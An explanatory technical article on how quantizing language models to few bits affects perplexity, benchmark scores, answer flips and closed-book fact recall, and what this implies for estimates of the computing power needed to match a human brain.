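# What perplexity and standard benchmarks miss in quantized language models, and what this means for brain-compute estimates

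## Quantization, perplexity and why the number of bits matters for brain estimates

Quantization means storing a neural network's numbers, or computing with them, less precisely, with fewer bits per number. Developers usually publish large language models with 16 bits per learned number, but people who run them on their own machines often use copies with 4 or 5. According to the documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool, Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion learned numbers, takes up 14.96 GiB at 16 bits and 4.58 GiB in a popular 4-bit format, which also produces text about two and a half times as fast.

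Quantization affects estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain. Arithmetic on short integers takes simpler circuits, which use less chip area and power, as Elhoushi and Johnson explain in *any4* (2025). So if networks work at 4 bits, a machine matching the brain may need less hardware than a count of 16-bit or 32-bit operations suggests. But people usually say a quantized model works if it keeps its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, and its scores on a few standard benchmarks. If those tests miss lost abilities, anyone who bases a brain estimate on them will assume too few bits.

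Brain estimates usually count FLOPs, or floating-point operations. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers, each stored as a set of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimates that the brain's synapses receive a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ nerve impulses per second, and in the simplest version budgets one FLOP for each. This count doesn't specify how many bits each FLOP needs, so Carlsmith guesses 8, compared with 32 for a standard FLOP. According to Carlsmith's survey of earlier estimates, Freitas (1996) packed the brain's signals into 64-bit words, while Bostrom (1998) allowed 5 bits per signal.

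### Bits and number formats

A number stored in b bits can take 2ᵇ values, so 16 bits allow 65,536 values, 8 bits allow 256 and 4 bits allow only 16. The number format determines which values these are. Integer formats such as INT8 and INT4 space them evenly. Floating-point formats such as FP16, FP8 and FP4 divide the bits between digits and an exponent, so the values are closer together near zero and farther apart away from it.

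The second arrangement suits neural networks somewhat better. Trained weights, the numbers a network learns, roughly follow a bell curve around zero with heavier tails, so an evenly spaced grid puts many of its levels where there are few weights. NF4 (NormalFloat4) goes further than FP4 by spacing its 16 values to match a bell curve.

In every format, the software must first bring the weights into range using a scale, a single higher-precision number shared by a group of weights. Most weights lie between −0.01 and 0.01, according to Elhoushi and Johnson, so rounding them directly to whole numbers would turn nearly all of them into zero.

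### Rounding six weights to 4 bits

The basic procedure is round-to-nearest. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, state it for the numbers that a network computes as it runs, and it works the same way for weights. In its simplest form, with b bits and a group of weights w:

step s = (largest |w| in the group) ÷ (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

stored integer = w ÷ s, rounded to the nearest whole number

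value read back = s × stored integer

At 4 bits the divisor is 7, and the stored integers run from −7 to 7. This example uses six invented weights: 0.04, −0.11, 0.17, −0.26, 0.35 and an outlier of 2.10. They are larger than typical weights to keep the decimals readable. The outlier is the largest weight, so the step is 2.10 ÷ 7 = 0.30. The last column gives the errors the other five would have in a group without the outlier, where the largest weight is 0.35 and the step is only 0.05.

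| Weight | Weight ÷ 0.30 | Stored integer | Value read back | Error | Error without the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| −0.11 | −0.37 | 0 | 0 | +0.11 | +0.01 |
| 0.17 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.30 | +0.13 | −0.02 |
| −0.26 | −0.87 | −1 | −0.30 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| 0.35 | 1.17 | 1 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 2.10 | 7.00 | 7 | 2.10 | 0 | – |

Quantization preserves the outlier exactly but makes the smaller weights less accurate. Two weights round to zero, and 0.17 and 0.35 become the same number although one is about twice the other. The average size of the error on the five small weights is 0.074, compared with 0.010 when the outlier is absent. Sathyanarayanan and Xu use "deadzone" for the band within half a step of zero, where values round to zero.

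Engineers limit this damage mainly by making the groups small, typically 32 to 256 weights, so that each outlier affects fewer weights. Each group then needs its own scale, and often an offset that shifts the grid when the weights are not centred on zero. If the scale and offset take 16 bits each and a group holds 128 weights, they add 32 ÷ 128 = 0.25 bits per weight, so "4-bit" weights take 4.25 bits. The software can also clip outliers. Halving the step in the example to 0.15 rounds the small weights more accurately, but the largest value the grid can hold is then 1.05, which cuts the outlier to half its size.

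*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the standard approximation for quantization error. When values are not clipped, it treats the error as spread evenly over one step of size s, so the variance is s²/12. Removing one bit roughly doubles the step and quadruples the variance. Going from 8 bits to 4 makes the step about 18 times as wide.

### What developers quantize, and when

Weights are easy to quantize because they stay fixed after training, so the software can round them once, in advance. Activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input, change with every input. In language models a few of them are also very large, which widens the rounding step for all the rest, as the outlier does in the table. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training*, also treat the KV cache as a target for quantization. This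 cache stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model reads or writes, and the model uses them again at every later token. The cache grows with the length of the text and can come to take up most of the memory. The model also reuses any error in the cache, so errors may build up over a long answer. *MultiAlloc* (2026) adds that some layers can use fewer bits than others, and that certain tokens contribute far more than their share of the error.

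In a common shorthand for bit widths, W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W4A4 means 4 bits for both. Some papers add a third number for the cache. *ConQuR* (2026), for example, compares 4-4-16 with 4-4-4.

Kurt notes that llama.cpp stores weights in few bits but generally keeps activations in floating point, although some of its routines briefly round them to 8 bits. A good result at W4A16 is therefore evidence that 4 bits are enough to store a weight, but weaker evidence that 4-bit arithmetic is enough. For estimates about operations, W4A4 results are more relevant.

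Accuracy also depends on when the rounding happens. Post-training quantization rounds a finished network with no further training. Quantization-aware training includes the rounding in the training loop so that the network can adapt to it. In the mechanism Song and colleagues describe, the network computes each forward pass with rounded copies of its weights. The software keeps the originals at full precision because most updates are too small to move a weight to the next grid level and would otherwise be lost. Training also needs the slope of the error with respect to each weight, but a rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its slope is zero. The usual solution, the straight-through estimator, computes the backward pass as if no rounding had taken place. This approximation is crude, but it often recovers accuracy that post-training quantization loses, especially at 4 bits and below.

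Post-training quantization tests whether a network trained at high precision still works at low precision. Quantization-aware training introduces low precision during training, either from the start or from some later point, to test whether the network can learn to work with it. This is the closer analogue to a brain, because a brain learned at whatever precision it has.

Most of the studies on quantized language models use post-training methods, and a few names recur:

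- GPTQ rounds the weights in batches and, after each batch, adjusts the weights still unrounded to offset the error so far.
- AWQ protects the weights that meet unusually large activations, by shrinking those activations and enlarging the weights by the same factor before rounding.
- Rotation multiplies a vector by an orthogonal matrix before rounding and undoes this afterwards, which spreads an outlier over all the coordinates: (8, 0, 0, 0) can become (4, 4, 4, 4), a vector of the same length with no outlier.
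- GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, and its Q4_K_M and Q2_K variants group weights into super-blocks of 256 with several scales in each, at nominal widths of 4 and 2 bits.

Many people run language models from GGUF files. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) reports over 200,000 of these files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It also reports that Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, downloads the Q4_K_M version of several well-known models by default.

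Quantization formats such as Q2_K and Q4_K_M use more bits per weight than their names suggest. Singh and colleagues put Q2_K at about 2.6 bits per weight, but llama.cpp's documentation lists 3.16 for Llama 3.1 8B, so a network said to work at 2 bits may be using more than 3. Kurt lists Q4_K_M at about 4.5 bits, but the documentation lists 4.89, and Kurt's own file, which is 69.4% smaller than the 16-bit original, also works out at 4.89. These formats probably use more bits because they store sensitive parts of the model, such as the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back, at higher precision.

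### Perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To measure perplexity, a tester runs the model over a text it has not trained on and records the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ÷ N )

Perplexity equals the Nth root of 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N). Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If quantization halves the last probability to 0.0625, the product falls to 1/128 and perplexity rises to about 5.04. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1.

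In a text of many thousands of tokens, a halved probability on one of them leaves no visible trace in the average.

Perplexity is useful for comparing a quantized model with its original because it takes little compute, needs no answer key, and responds to small changes in probabilities that would leave a multiple-choice answer unchanged. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) warns that perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies, a condition met here because quantization does not change the vocabulary. It also warns that a better perplexity does not guarantee better performance on a task, and advises confirming any gain on the task itself. Likewise, a perplexity that has barely worsened does not guarantee that task performance is nearly unchanged, so this also needs to be tested on the task.

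### What the standard benchmarks ask

MMLU, the best-known test of broad knowledge, has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects. Commonsense benchmarks are even simpler. In HellaSwag, the model reads the opening of an everyday scene and chooses one of four continuations. In PIQA, it chooses which of two ways of doing a household task would work, and in WinoGrande, it chooses which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence.

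Most of these questions are between a sentence and a short paragraph long. Even with five solved examples before the question, as is common for MMLU, the prompt usually fills no more than a page or two. The model outputs one letter, or nothing if the scoring program just picks the option to which the model gives the highest probability. A model that guesses scores 25% on a four-option test. Such benchmarks are still standard in the field. *ConQuR*, a rotation method from May 2026, supports its claims with perplexity and nine reasoning benchmarks that include no solved examples in the prompt.

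Kurt's measurements on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B show a typical result. The perplexities come from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that the model must solve by writing out several steps. The average also includes a test of instruction-following and a test of truthfulness.

| Format | Perplexity | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K | Average of five benchmarks |
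|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 7.32 | 63.50 | 72.51 | 77.63 | 69.47 |
| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 7.33 | 63.43 | 72.52 | 77.48 | 69.41 |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 7.56 | 62.43 | 72.35 | 77.41 | 69.15 |
| Q3_K_S (3-bit) | 8.96 | 59.31 | 71.87 | 68.31 | 65.49 |

On these figures the 4-bit model is nearly as good as the original, and claims that 4 bits are enough rest largely on results like these. At 3 bits, the score on GSM8K, the only benchmark in the table that requires a written chain of steps, drops by more than nine points, while the HellaSwag score drops by less than one. Someone who had run only HellaSwag would have concluded that quantizing to 3 bits barely affects the model.

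Perplexity did reflect the damage at 3 bits, but it is poor at distinguishing degrees of milder damage. Three of Kurt's 5-bit formats have the same perplexity, 7.43, but score 79.08, 78.47 and 75.66 on GSM8K. Some of that spread may be chance, since two of the three scores are higher than the original model's and Kurt cautions against treating such gains as real improvements.

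## Average scores and the answer changes they hide

### Evaluations that support 4-bit precision

In 2023, Tim Dettmers and Luke Zettlemoyer made the best-known early case for 4-bit weights. They ran more than 35,000 experiments on models with 19 million to 176 billion weights, stored at 3 to 16 bits each, and measured accuracy on short tasks. For a given amount of memory, 4 bits almost always gave the highest accuracy, because a larger model at 4 bits was more accurate than a smaller one at 8 or 16.

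Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, found the same pattern in two recent "decision models", which choose one option from a fixed list. At 4 bits, the 27-billion-weight model takes up 16.6 GB, slightly less than its 9-billion-weight sibling at 16 bits, and it scored about 1.45 percentage points higher on 31,275 public questions. Such comparisons show that 4 bits are a good use of memory, but not that a 4-bit model matches its own 16-bit original. People assume such a match when they lower only the bits in a brain estimate and keep the number of operations fixed.

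Two large evaluations from 2024 compared quantized models with their originals. Jin and colleagues used ten benchmarks of knowledge, alignment and efficiency. They found that 4-bit models could perform about as well as the originals, and that perplexity was a usable proxy for most of the benchmarks. Kurtic and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations on the Llama 3.1 family. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) summarise those results as showing that 8-bit floating point was effectively lossless, 8-bit integers reduced accuracy only slightly, and 4-bit weights did better than expected.

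Raw scores flatter a damaged model, because they include the points that guessing would earn. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, therefore subtract chance before they compute retention, the share of the original score that the quantized model keeps:

retention = (quantized score − chance score) ÷ (original score − chance score)

On MMLU, Kurt's 3-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B kept 93% of the original's raw score (59.31 ÷ 63.50), but only 89% after subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing from both scores (34.31 ÷ 38.50).

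Zhou and colleagues tested 76 quantized configurations, drawn from five model families and four rounding methods, on 11 benchmarks. They rounded the weights but not the activations. For models with 7 to 14 billion weights, overall retention at 4 bits ranged from 87% to 99%. At 3 bits, retention depended heavily on the method. Round-to-nearest kept 38% to 76%, while SpQR, which stores a small share of sensitive weights at higher precision, kept 89% to 95%.

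Size mattered as much as method. This table gives retention in percent for Qwen3 models rounded with GPTQ:

| Precision and type of task | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, all tasks | 100.7 | 100.8 | 100.1 | 100.2 | 100.1 |
| 4-bit, all tasks | 70.8 | 80.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
| 3-bit, commonsense | 55.3 | 70.2 | 85.2 | 89.5 | 93.7 |
| 3-bit, knowledge | 15.5 | 39.0 | 66.3 | 77.4 | 83.6 |
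| 3-bit, reasoning | 20.9 | 23.5 | 65.7 | 76.5 | 86.4 |
| 2-bit, all tasks | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

The 14-billion-weight model loses very little at 4 bits, while the smallest model loses almost 30% of its above-chance performance. At 2 bits, larger size no longer helps. Zhou and colleagues link the advantage of large models partly to rounding errors growing less from layer to layer.

How far scores fall also depends on the type of question. Zhou and colleagues report results for 25 combinations of model and method at 3 bits, using models of 7 to 14 billion weights. In all 25, the model kept a larger share of its commonsense score than of its knowledge or reasoning score. Reasoning had the largest proportional drop in 15 combinations and knowledge in the other 10. An average made up mostly of commonsense questions will therefore understate the damage to knowledge and reasoning.

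A year earlier, much the same team had put numbers on these differences. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to accuracy in a set of 293 GPTQ configurations:

−ln(adjusted accuracy) = A × Nᵅ × (log₂ B)ᵝ × (log₂ C)ᵞ × Gᵟ

Adjusted accuracy is (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance). N is the number of weights, B is the number of bits per weight, C is the number of sample texts GPTQ uses to tune its rounding, and G is the number of weights that share a scale. A more negative exponent β means a larger loss when bits are removed. On Qwen3 models, β was −0.964 for recalling facts, −0.982 for applying knowledge and −1.356 for reasoning.

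That makes reasoning about 40% more sensitive by exponent, but the gap in scores is modest. For a task with an adjusted accuracy of 80% at 4 bits, the formula predicts 73.6% at 3 bits if the task is reasoning and 75.6% if it is recall. On Llama 3 models, the exponents were −1.645 for reasoning and −1.596 for recall, which gives 72.1% and 72.4%. Reasoning was the most sensitive in both families, but only slightly so on Llama 3. The reasoning group also mixes GSM8K, which needs written solutions, with multiple-choice science questions that need one letter, and this may make the result less clear.

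The main fit leaves out 2-bit models, which behaved differently. Smaller groups and more sample texts restored some of the ability to recall and apply knowledge in those with at least 4 billion weights, but no setting restored reasoning.

### How an average can hide a loss

Most tokens in ordinary text do not depend on rare knowledge. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a test text do, such as the surname of a minor composer, and that quantization cuts the model's probability for each of them from 0.5 to 0.05 but leaves the other tokens' probabilities unchanged. The negative log-probability of each affected token rises by ln 10, about 2.303. The average over all tokens rises by 0.01 × 2.303 = 0.023, which multiplies perplexity by e^0.023, or about 1.023, an increase of only 2.3%.

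For comparison, the perplexity of Kurt's 4-bit model was 3.3% higher than the original's. A loss of rare facts on this scale could account for some or all of that rise, but so could slightly worse predictions on every token, and perplexity alone can't show which happened. Small gains elsewhere could also cancel the rise caused by the lost facts. If the other 99% of tokens each became 2.4% more probable (from 0.500 to 0.512, for instance), perplexity would not change.

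In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme version of this cancellation by adding random noise to the log-probabilities of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights. Without noise, the model's top prediction matched the actual next token 61.3% of the time. With noise of standard deviation 1, 3 and 5, this fell to 58.2%, 42.5% and 21.5%, but perplexity stayed at 5.70.

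This experiment probably overstates how much damage perplexity can miss. The unchanged perplexity suggests that Dutta and colleagues did not rescale the noisy probabilities to add up to 1. A working model always rescales them. Noise in log-probabilities tends to push the total above 1, so rescaling would have lowered the typical probability and raised perplexity. Cancellation can hide part of the damage in a real quantized model, but it is unlikely to hide damage this severe.

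Accuracy can hide changes in the same way. Suppose a model and its quantized copy each answer 1,000 questions, and that 60 right answers become wrong while 55 wrong answers become right. The score falls by only half a percentage point, but 115 answers (11.5%) have switched between right and wrong, a change called a flip. The 60 lost answers may also understate how much knowledge the model lost. A model that lost the knowledge needed for 80 four-option questions, and guessed instead, would still get about 20 of them right, so only about 60 would become wrong.

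### Comparing answers one by one

Dutta and colleagues counted flips in chat versions of Llama 2 and Yi under six quantization schemes. Across seven standard tasks, accuracy usually stayed within two points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. These are some of their MMLU results, with the score change in percentage points:

| Scheme | Llama 2 7B: score change | Llama 2 7B: flips | Llama 2 70B: score change | Llama 2 70B: flips |
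|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, W8A16 | +0.08 | 0.60% | −0.01 | 0.26% |
| bitsandbytes, W8A8 | −0.30 | 4.15% | −0.55 | 3.32% |
| SmoothQuant, W8A8 | −2.36 | 13.62% | −0.24 | 3.73% |
| GPTQ, W4A16 | −0.58 | 8.26% | −0.45 | 4.26% |
| AWQ, W4A16 | −0.62 | 7.50% | −0.76 | 4.05% |

Rounding only the weights to 8 bits flipped almost no answers. The two schemes that also rounded activations to 8 bits flipped several times as many, and on the smaller model SmoothQuant flipped more than either 4-bit weight format. Some of SmoothQuant's flips may come from the software, because Dutta and colleagues ran it on a different engine from the other schemes. Even so, the difference is a reason not to treat the number of bits needed to store weights as evidence of the precision needed for arithmetic.

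Gains nearly match losses, although random damage might be expected to break right answers more easily than it repairs wrong ones. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the top margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. On MMLU, the 70-billion-weight model had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change.

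Their AWQ results for that model show how gains can offset most of the losses. Out of every 1,000 questions, the original answered about 632 correctly, and the 4-bit copy got 24 of those wrong. The copy also changed 35 of the original's 368 wrong answers, and about 16 of the new answers were right. That is nearly half, while choosing at random among the other three options would give a third. The difference is presumably because a model that is narrowly wrong often has the correct answer as its second choice.

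Whether balanced flips matter depends on the purpose. Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should be a drop-in replacement for the original, and a user who relies on particular answers will notice flips. For estimating how many bits intelligence needs, different answers of equal quality are no loss, so flips matter only if they hide a loss of some particular ability.

Dutta and colleagues looked for such a loss in MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 graded out of 10. The original 70-billion-weight model scored 7.43, and its six quantized copies scored between 6.80 and 7.23. Noise in GPT-4's grading could account for some of these drops, which makes them weaker evidence of a loss. The 8-bit GPTQ copy lost 0.2 points although it had flipped only 0.26% of MMLU answers, and one 8-bit copy of the 13-billion-weight model beat its original by 0.35. Dutta and colleagues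 attribute gains like this to the same noise.

They also recommend a second measure, KL divergence, which compares the whole set of probabilities that two models give to the next token. If the original gives token v the probability p(v) and the quantized model gives it q(v), then

KL = sum over all v of p(v) × ln( p(v) ÷ q(v) )

The divergence at each token is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it is never negative. When testers average it over many tokens, gains on some therefore cannot cancel losses on others. On MMLU, ranking quantized models by divergence gave almost the same order as ranking them by flips, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

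The two measures can still give different results for a single answer. Suppose the original model gives options A and B probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, and quantization reverses them. The answer flips, although KL is only 0.003. If the probabilities instead go from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.70 and 0.30, KL is 0.20 but the answer stays the same. Neither accuracy nor a count of flips would register this much larger change.

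Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied how flips relate to KL divergence in 802 compressed or disturbed copies of 19 models. Felicio counts a flip whenever the most probable next token changes, whether or not the token was correct. For small disturbances, the shift in the gap between the top two tokens is proportional to the size of the disturbance, and so is the number of flips. KL grows with the square of that size. The number of flips is therefore roughly proportional to the square root of KL, so a method that cuts KL to a quarter only halves the flips.

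The conversion from KL to flips also depends on the text. In school mathematics, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence, so the same average KL means fewer flips than in ordinary prose. KL therefore ranks methods reliably within a report that uses the same model and text for all of them. Felicio compared pairs of results whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. KL put 0.2% of these pairs in the wrong order when both results came from the same model and text, and about 11% when they came from different models and texts.

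Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, misordered about 1%. It is also easier to interpret, because the share of tokens that flip is usually close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05.

### The 31.8% flip rate in *The Illusion of Equivalency*

Some published flip rates are much higher than these. Rababah and colleagues tested four models in llama.cpp formats from 8 bits down to 2. They report a "decision flip rate" of 31.8% for their best case, a 6-bit Mistral model on ARC, a set of school science questions. If 6-bit rounding really changed nearly a third of a model's answers, that would seriously undermine claims that networks tolerate low precision.

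A common source of false flips is answer extraction, in which a program searches the model's written reply for its choice and sometimes misreads it. This cannot explain the flips here, because Rababah and colleagues had the software compute the probability of each option and take the highest instead of reading a written reply.

They calculated the figure by subtracting "correctness agreement", the share of questions that both models answer correctly, from 100%. Correctness agreement was 68.2%, but the remainder includes questions that both models got wrong, which are not flips. The original scored 80.8% and the 6-bit copy 71.0%, so the actual flip rate is 80.8 + 71.0 − 2 × 68.2 = 15.4%. Both models were wrong on the remaining 16.4% of questions.

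Even 15.4% is suspiciously high for 6 bits, and most of it probably isn't due to rounding. The same calculation gives 16.2% at 8 bits and 16.0% for the 4-bit Q4_K format, so halving the bits made almost no difference. Most of the change in scores occurs between the original and the 8-bit copy. At 8 bits, Mistral's ARC score falls from 80.8% to 71.0%, while Vicuna's rises from 59.4% to 69.9%. Mistral's perplexity rises from 5.54 to 6.98 at 8 bits, whereas Kurt found a rise of just 0.01 in the same format. At Q4_K, it is only slightly higher, at 7.06. The most likely explanation is that Rababah and colleagues tested the originals with different software, prompts or text lengths from the quantized copies.

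On WinoGrande, the original models scored between 52% and 57%, close to the 50% that guessing gives on its two-option questions. Vicuna scored 52% both before and after 6-bit rounding, yet about 45% of its answers flipped, which is about how often two independent guessers would differ.

### The noise floor

Some flips occur even without quantization, and a fair count has to allow for them. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and these small differences are enough to change some answers. The order can change with the hardware, the software or the number of requests a server handles at once.

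In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) measured this floor for Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions from harder benchmarks. They reran the original model, ran it on other hardware and software, and compared the results with those of quantized copies, most of them published by Kurtic's team. The numbers of lost and gained answers below follow from the paper's flip rates and score changes.

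| Version compared with the original | Flips | Lost per 1,000 questions | Gained per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, second run | 1.3% | 6 | 7 |
| Original, on older GPUs | 2.7% | 13 | 14 |
| FP8 weights and activations | 8.7% | 43 | 44 |
| FP8 attention and KV cache | 9.0% | 49 | 41 |
| 4-bit weights (W4A16) | 12.6% | 72 | 55 |

The two FP8 versions flip answers almost equally often, but only one got worse. Kübler and colleagues conclude that a flip rate alone cannot show degradation, and that testers should check whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance allows. If quantization did no net harm, each flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. In the example of 60 lost and 55 gained answers, a split at least that unfavourable would then occur by chance about 35% of the time, so the half-point drop is no evidence of a loss. For the 4-bit model in the table, the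 probability is below one in a hundred trillion.

The same reasoning shows how many questions a test needs to detect a small loss. When there is no real loss, the standard error of the score difference is √(flip rate / number of questions). With 1,000 questions and 11.5% flips, that is about 1.07 points. At the same flip rate, the test would need about 18,400 questions for a half-point loss to equal two standard errors. Many evaluations are smaller than that, so "no significant loss" may mean only that the test was too small to detect a loss of this size.

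These results fit those of Kurtic and colleagues better than the difference in tone suggests. The 8-billion-weight Llama model lost nothing measurable with FP8 weights and activations. With 4-bit weights, it lost 1.7 points and Mistral Small lost 0.9, both small but statistically significant losses. A 4-bit Llama 3.3 70B lost 39 points, but Kübler and colleagues attribute this mainly to a software bug, because the same copy did much better on another engine.

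Blagojevich and Sunderland separated the sources of noise more finely by putting the same 2,400 questions to their two decision models after restarting the server, switching engine, changing the number of requests processed together, or swapping one low-level routine. None of these changed more than 0.92% of decisions, and restarting llama.cpp changed none. Rounding to the 8-bit Q8_0 format changed 0.88% and 1.04% of decisions in the two models, barely distinguishable from the effect of the largest noise source. Q4_K_M changed 5.8% and 3.5%. NVFP4, which uses 4 bits for activations as well as weights, changed 5.8% and 5.7%, about six or seven times the effect of the largest noise source.

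Across all 31,275 questions, the 27-billion-weight model in Q4_K_M gave 436 worse answers and 430 better ones, a net loss of six. In NVFP4 it gave 762 worse and 560 better, and its score fell by 0.65 points. The smaller model's score fell by 0.95 points. So in these models 4-bit arithmetic measurably lowered scores, while 4-bit storage had little or no effect, although the two formats also differ in other ways.

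One repeat may not be enough to establish the floor. Blagojevich and Sunderland started the larger NVFP4 model three times with identical settings. Two of the runs differed from each other on 4 decisions, and each differed from the third on 22. They recommend running the original and quantized models on the same engine, restarting the quantized model more than once, and reporting the largest difference between restarts alongside separate counts of better and worse answers. The comparison should also include full-precision repeats, ideally on the same questions and with answers of the same length. The floor was higher in Kübler and colleagues' tests, some of which required written answers, than in these single-choice decisions.

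KL divergence is also above zero when only the order of the arithmetic changes. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) reports a total of 0.17 to 0.22 for a 768-token passage from Qwen3-8B, or about 0.0003 per token. In Felicio's round-to-nearest tests, 4-bit models had a median of 0.108 per token, several hundred times as much, so changes in arithmetic order cannot explain their divergence.

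### Whether flips are only borderline questions

Most flips occur on questions where the original model gave no answer a clear lead in probability, and flips limited to such questions might be harmless. In the smaller of Blagojevich and Sunderland's models, the original gave its first choice a probability below 0.7 on 16% of questions. Those questions contained all the flips from Q8_0, 90% of those from Q4_K_M and 86% of those from NVFP4. NVFP4 changed 11 answers on the 18,125 questions where the original gave its first choice a probability of at least 0.9.

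*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports a similar result for reward models, which score answers and help train other models. It treats quantization as random noise added to the margin between two answers' scores. In 30 combinations of model and rounding method, at least 89% of flips occurred where the original margin was less than twice the typical size of the noise.

The pattern is weaker in language models that judge other models' answers. A 4-bit Qwen2.5 judge with 3 billion weights changed 37.6% of its decisions, more than the 23.6% that the noise model predicted, and some of the changed decisions had margins three to five times the noise. A judge with 7 billion weights changed 6.4% of its decisions, while its accuracy rose by 0.07 points.

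Kübler and colleagues ran the original Llama model ten times on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with some randomness in its choice of words. Most of the 4-bit model's flips were on questions that the original got right in some runs and wrong in others, but about 14% were on questions that the original got right every time or wrong every time.

Questions answered by a small margin can still be important. A model may have a small margin on a rare fact because the fact appeared only a few times in its training data. Noise that changes only small-margin answers could then remove mainly rare knowledge. Checking whether this happens requires tests that separate rare facts from common ones, because neither a flip rate nor an average score distinguishes them.

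Quantization can also weaken answers that do not flip. *HiFA4* (2026) examined questions that a model answered correctly both at 16 bits and with 4-bit attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. Direct rounding to 4 bits still narrowed the margins on these questions. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama propose that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion to their size. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) tested this on a small text-classifying network and found instead that rounding lowered large and small margins by about the same amount, with more noise at fewer bits. Either way, a further disturbance can more easily overturn a correct answer whose margin has narrowed.

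The number of flips does not measure how harmful they are either. Felicio compressed Gemma-3-4B by deleting weights in two ways, matched so that both versions had a KL of 0.10 on the math problems in GSM8K and nearly the same flip rate. One version lost 33.3 points of accuracy on GSM8K, while the other gained 4.8.

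## Tests of rare facts and rare words

A closed-book question, such as who composed a certain opera, gives the model no text to consult, so it must answer from its weights. Such questions are the most direct check on whether quantization removes rare knowledge that perplexity and standard benchmarks barely measure. Jaiswal and colleagues raised the problem in 2023 with LLM-KICK, a set of knowledge-heavy tests for compressed models. According to Singh and colleagues, LLM-KICK showed that models could lose much of their ability on such tasks while their perplexity barely changed. The clearest case was pruning, which deletes weights instead of rounding them as quantization does, so the results left open how much knowledge quantization removes.

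### Closed-book questions with 4-bit activations

Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested four models with roughly 2 to 4 billion weights. They rounded the inputs of every linear layer (a layer that multiplies activations by weights) to 4 bits. Before rounding, they rotated the activations to spread out outliers, and they clipped at the level that gave the lowest perplexity, so these 4-bit models were close to their best.

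Each model answered 1,000 quiz questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 real Google searches from NQ-Open. The prompt contained five solved examples, and an answer counted only if it exactly matched an accepted one. The models also answered questions from CoQA, where a short passage in the prompt contains the answer. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores, with losses given as shares of the original model's score. The models in the W4A4 rows also have 4-bit GPTQ weights.

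| Model | Widths | Perplexity rise | TriviaQA loss | NQ-Open loss | CoQA loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | W16A4 | 7% | 10% | 15% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | W4A4 | 12% | 24% | 31% | 4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | W16A4 | 16% | 17% | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | W4A4 | 20% | 26% | 39% | 5% |
| Qwen3-4B | W16A4 | 10% | 13% | 23% | 1% |
| Qwen3-4B | W4A4 | 13% | 19% | 31% | 2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | W16A4 | 6% | 14% | 11% | 1% |
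| Gemma-2-2B | W4A4 | 9% | 17% | 25% | 3% |

With 4-bit activations alone, perplexity rose by 6% to 16% and closed-book scores fell by 10% to 23%. Perplexity and accuracy have no common unit, so the difference between these percentages means little by itself. The comparison with CoQA is more informative. The same models lost at most 4% there, where the prompt contains the answer, so they could still understand a question and reply in the right form. They had mainly lost the ability to produce facts that weren't in the prompt.

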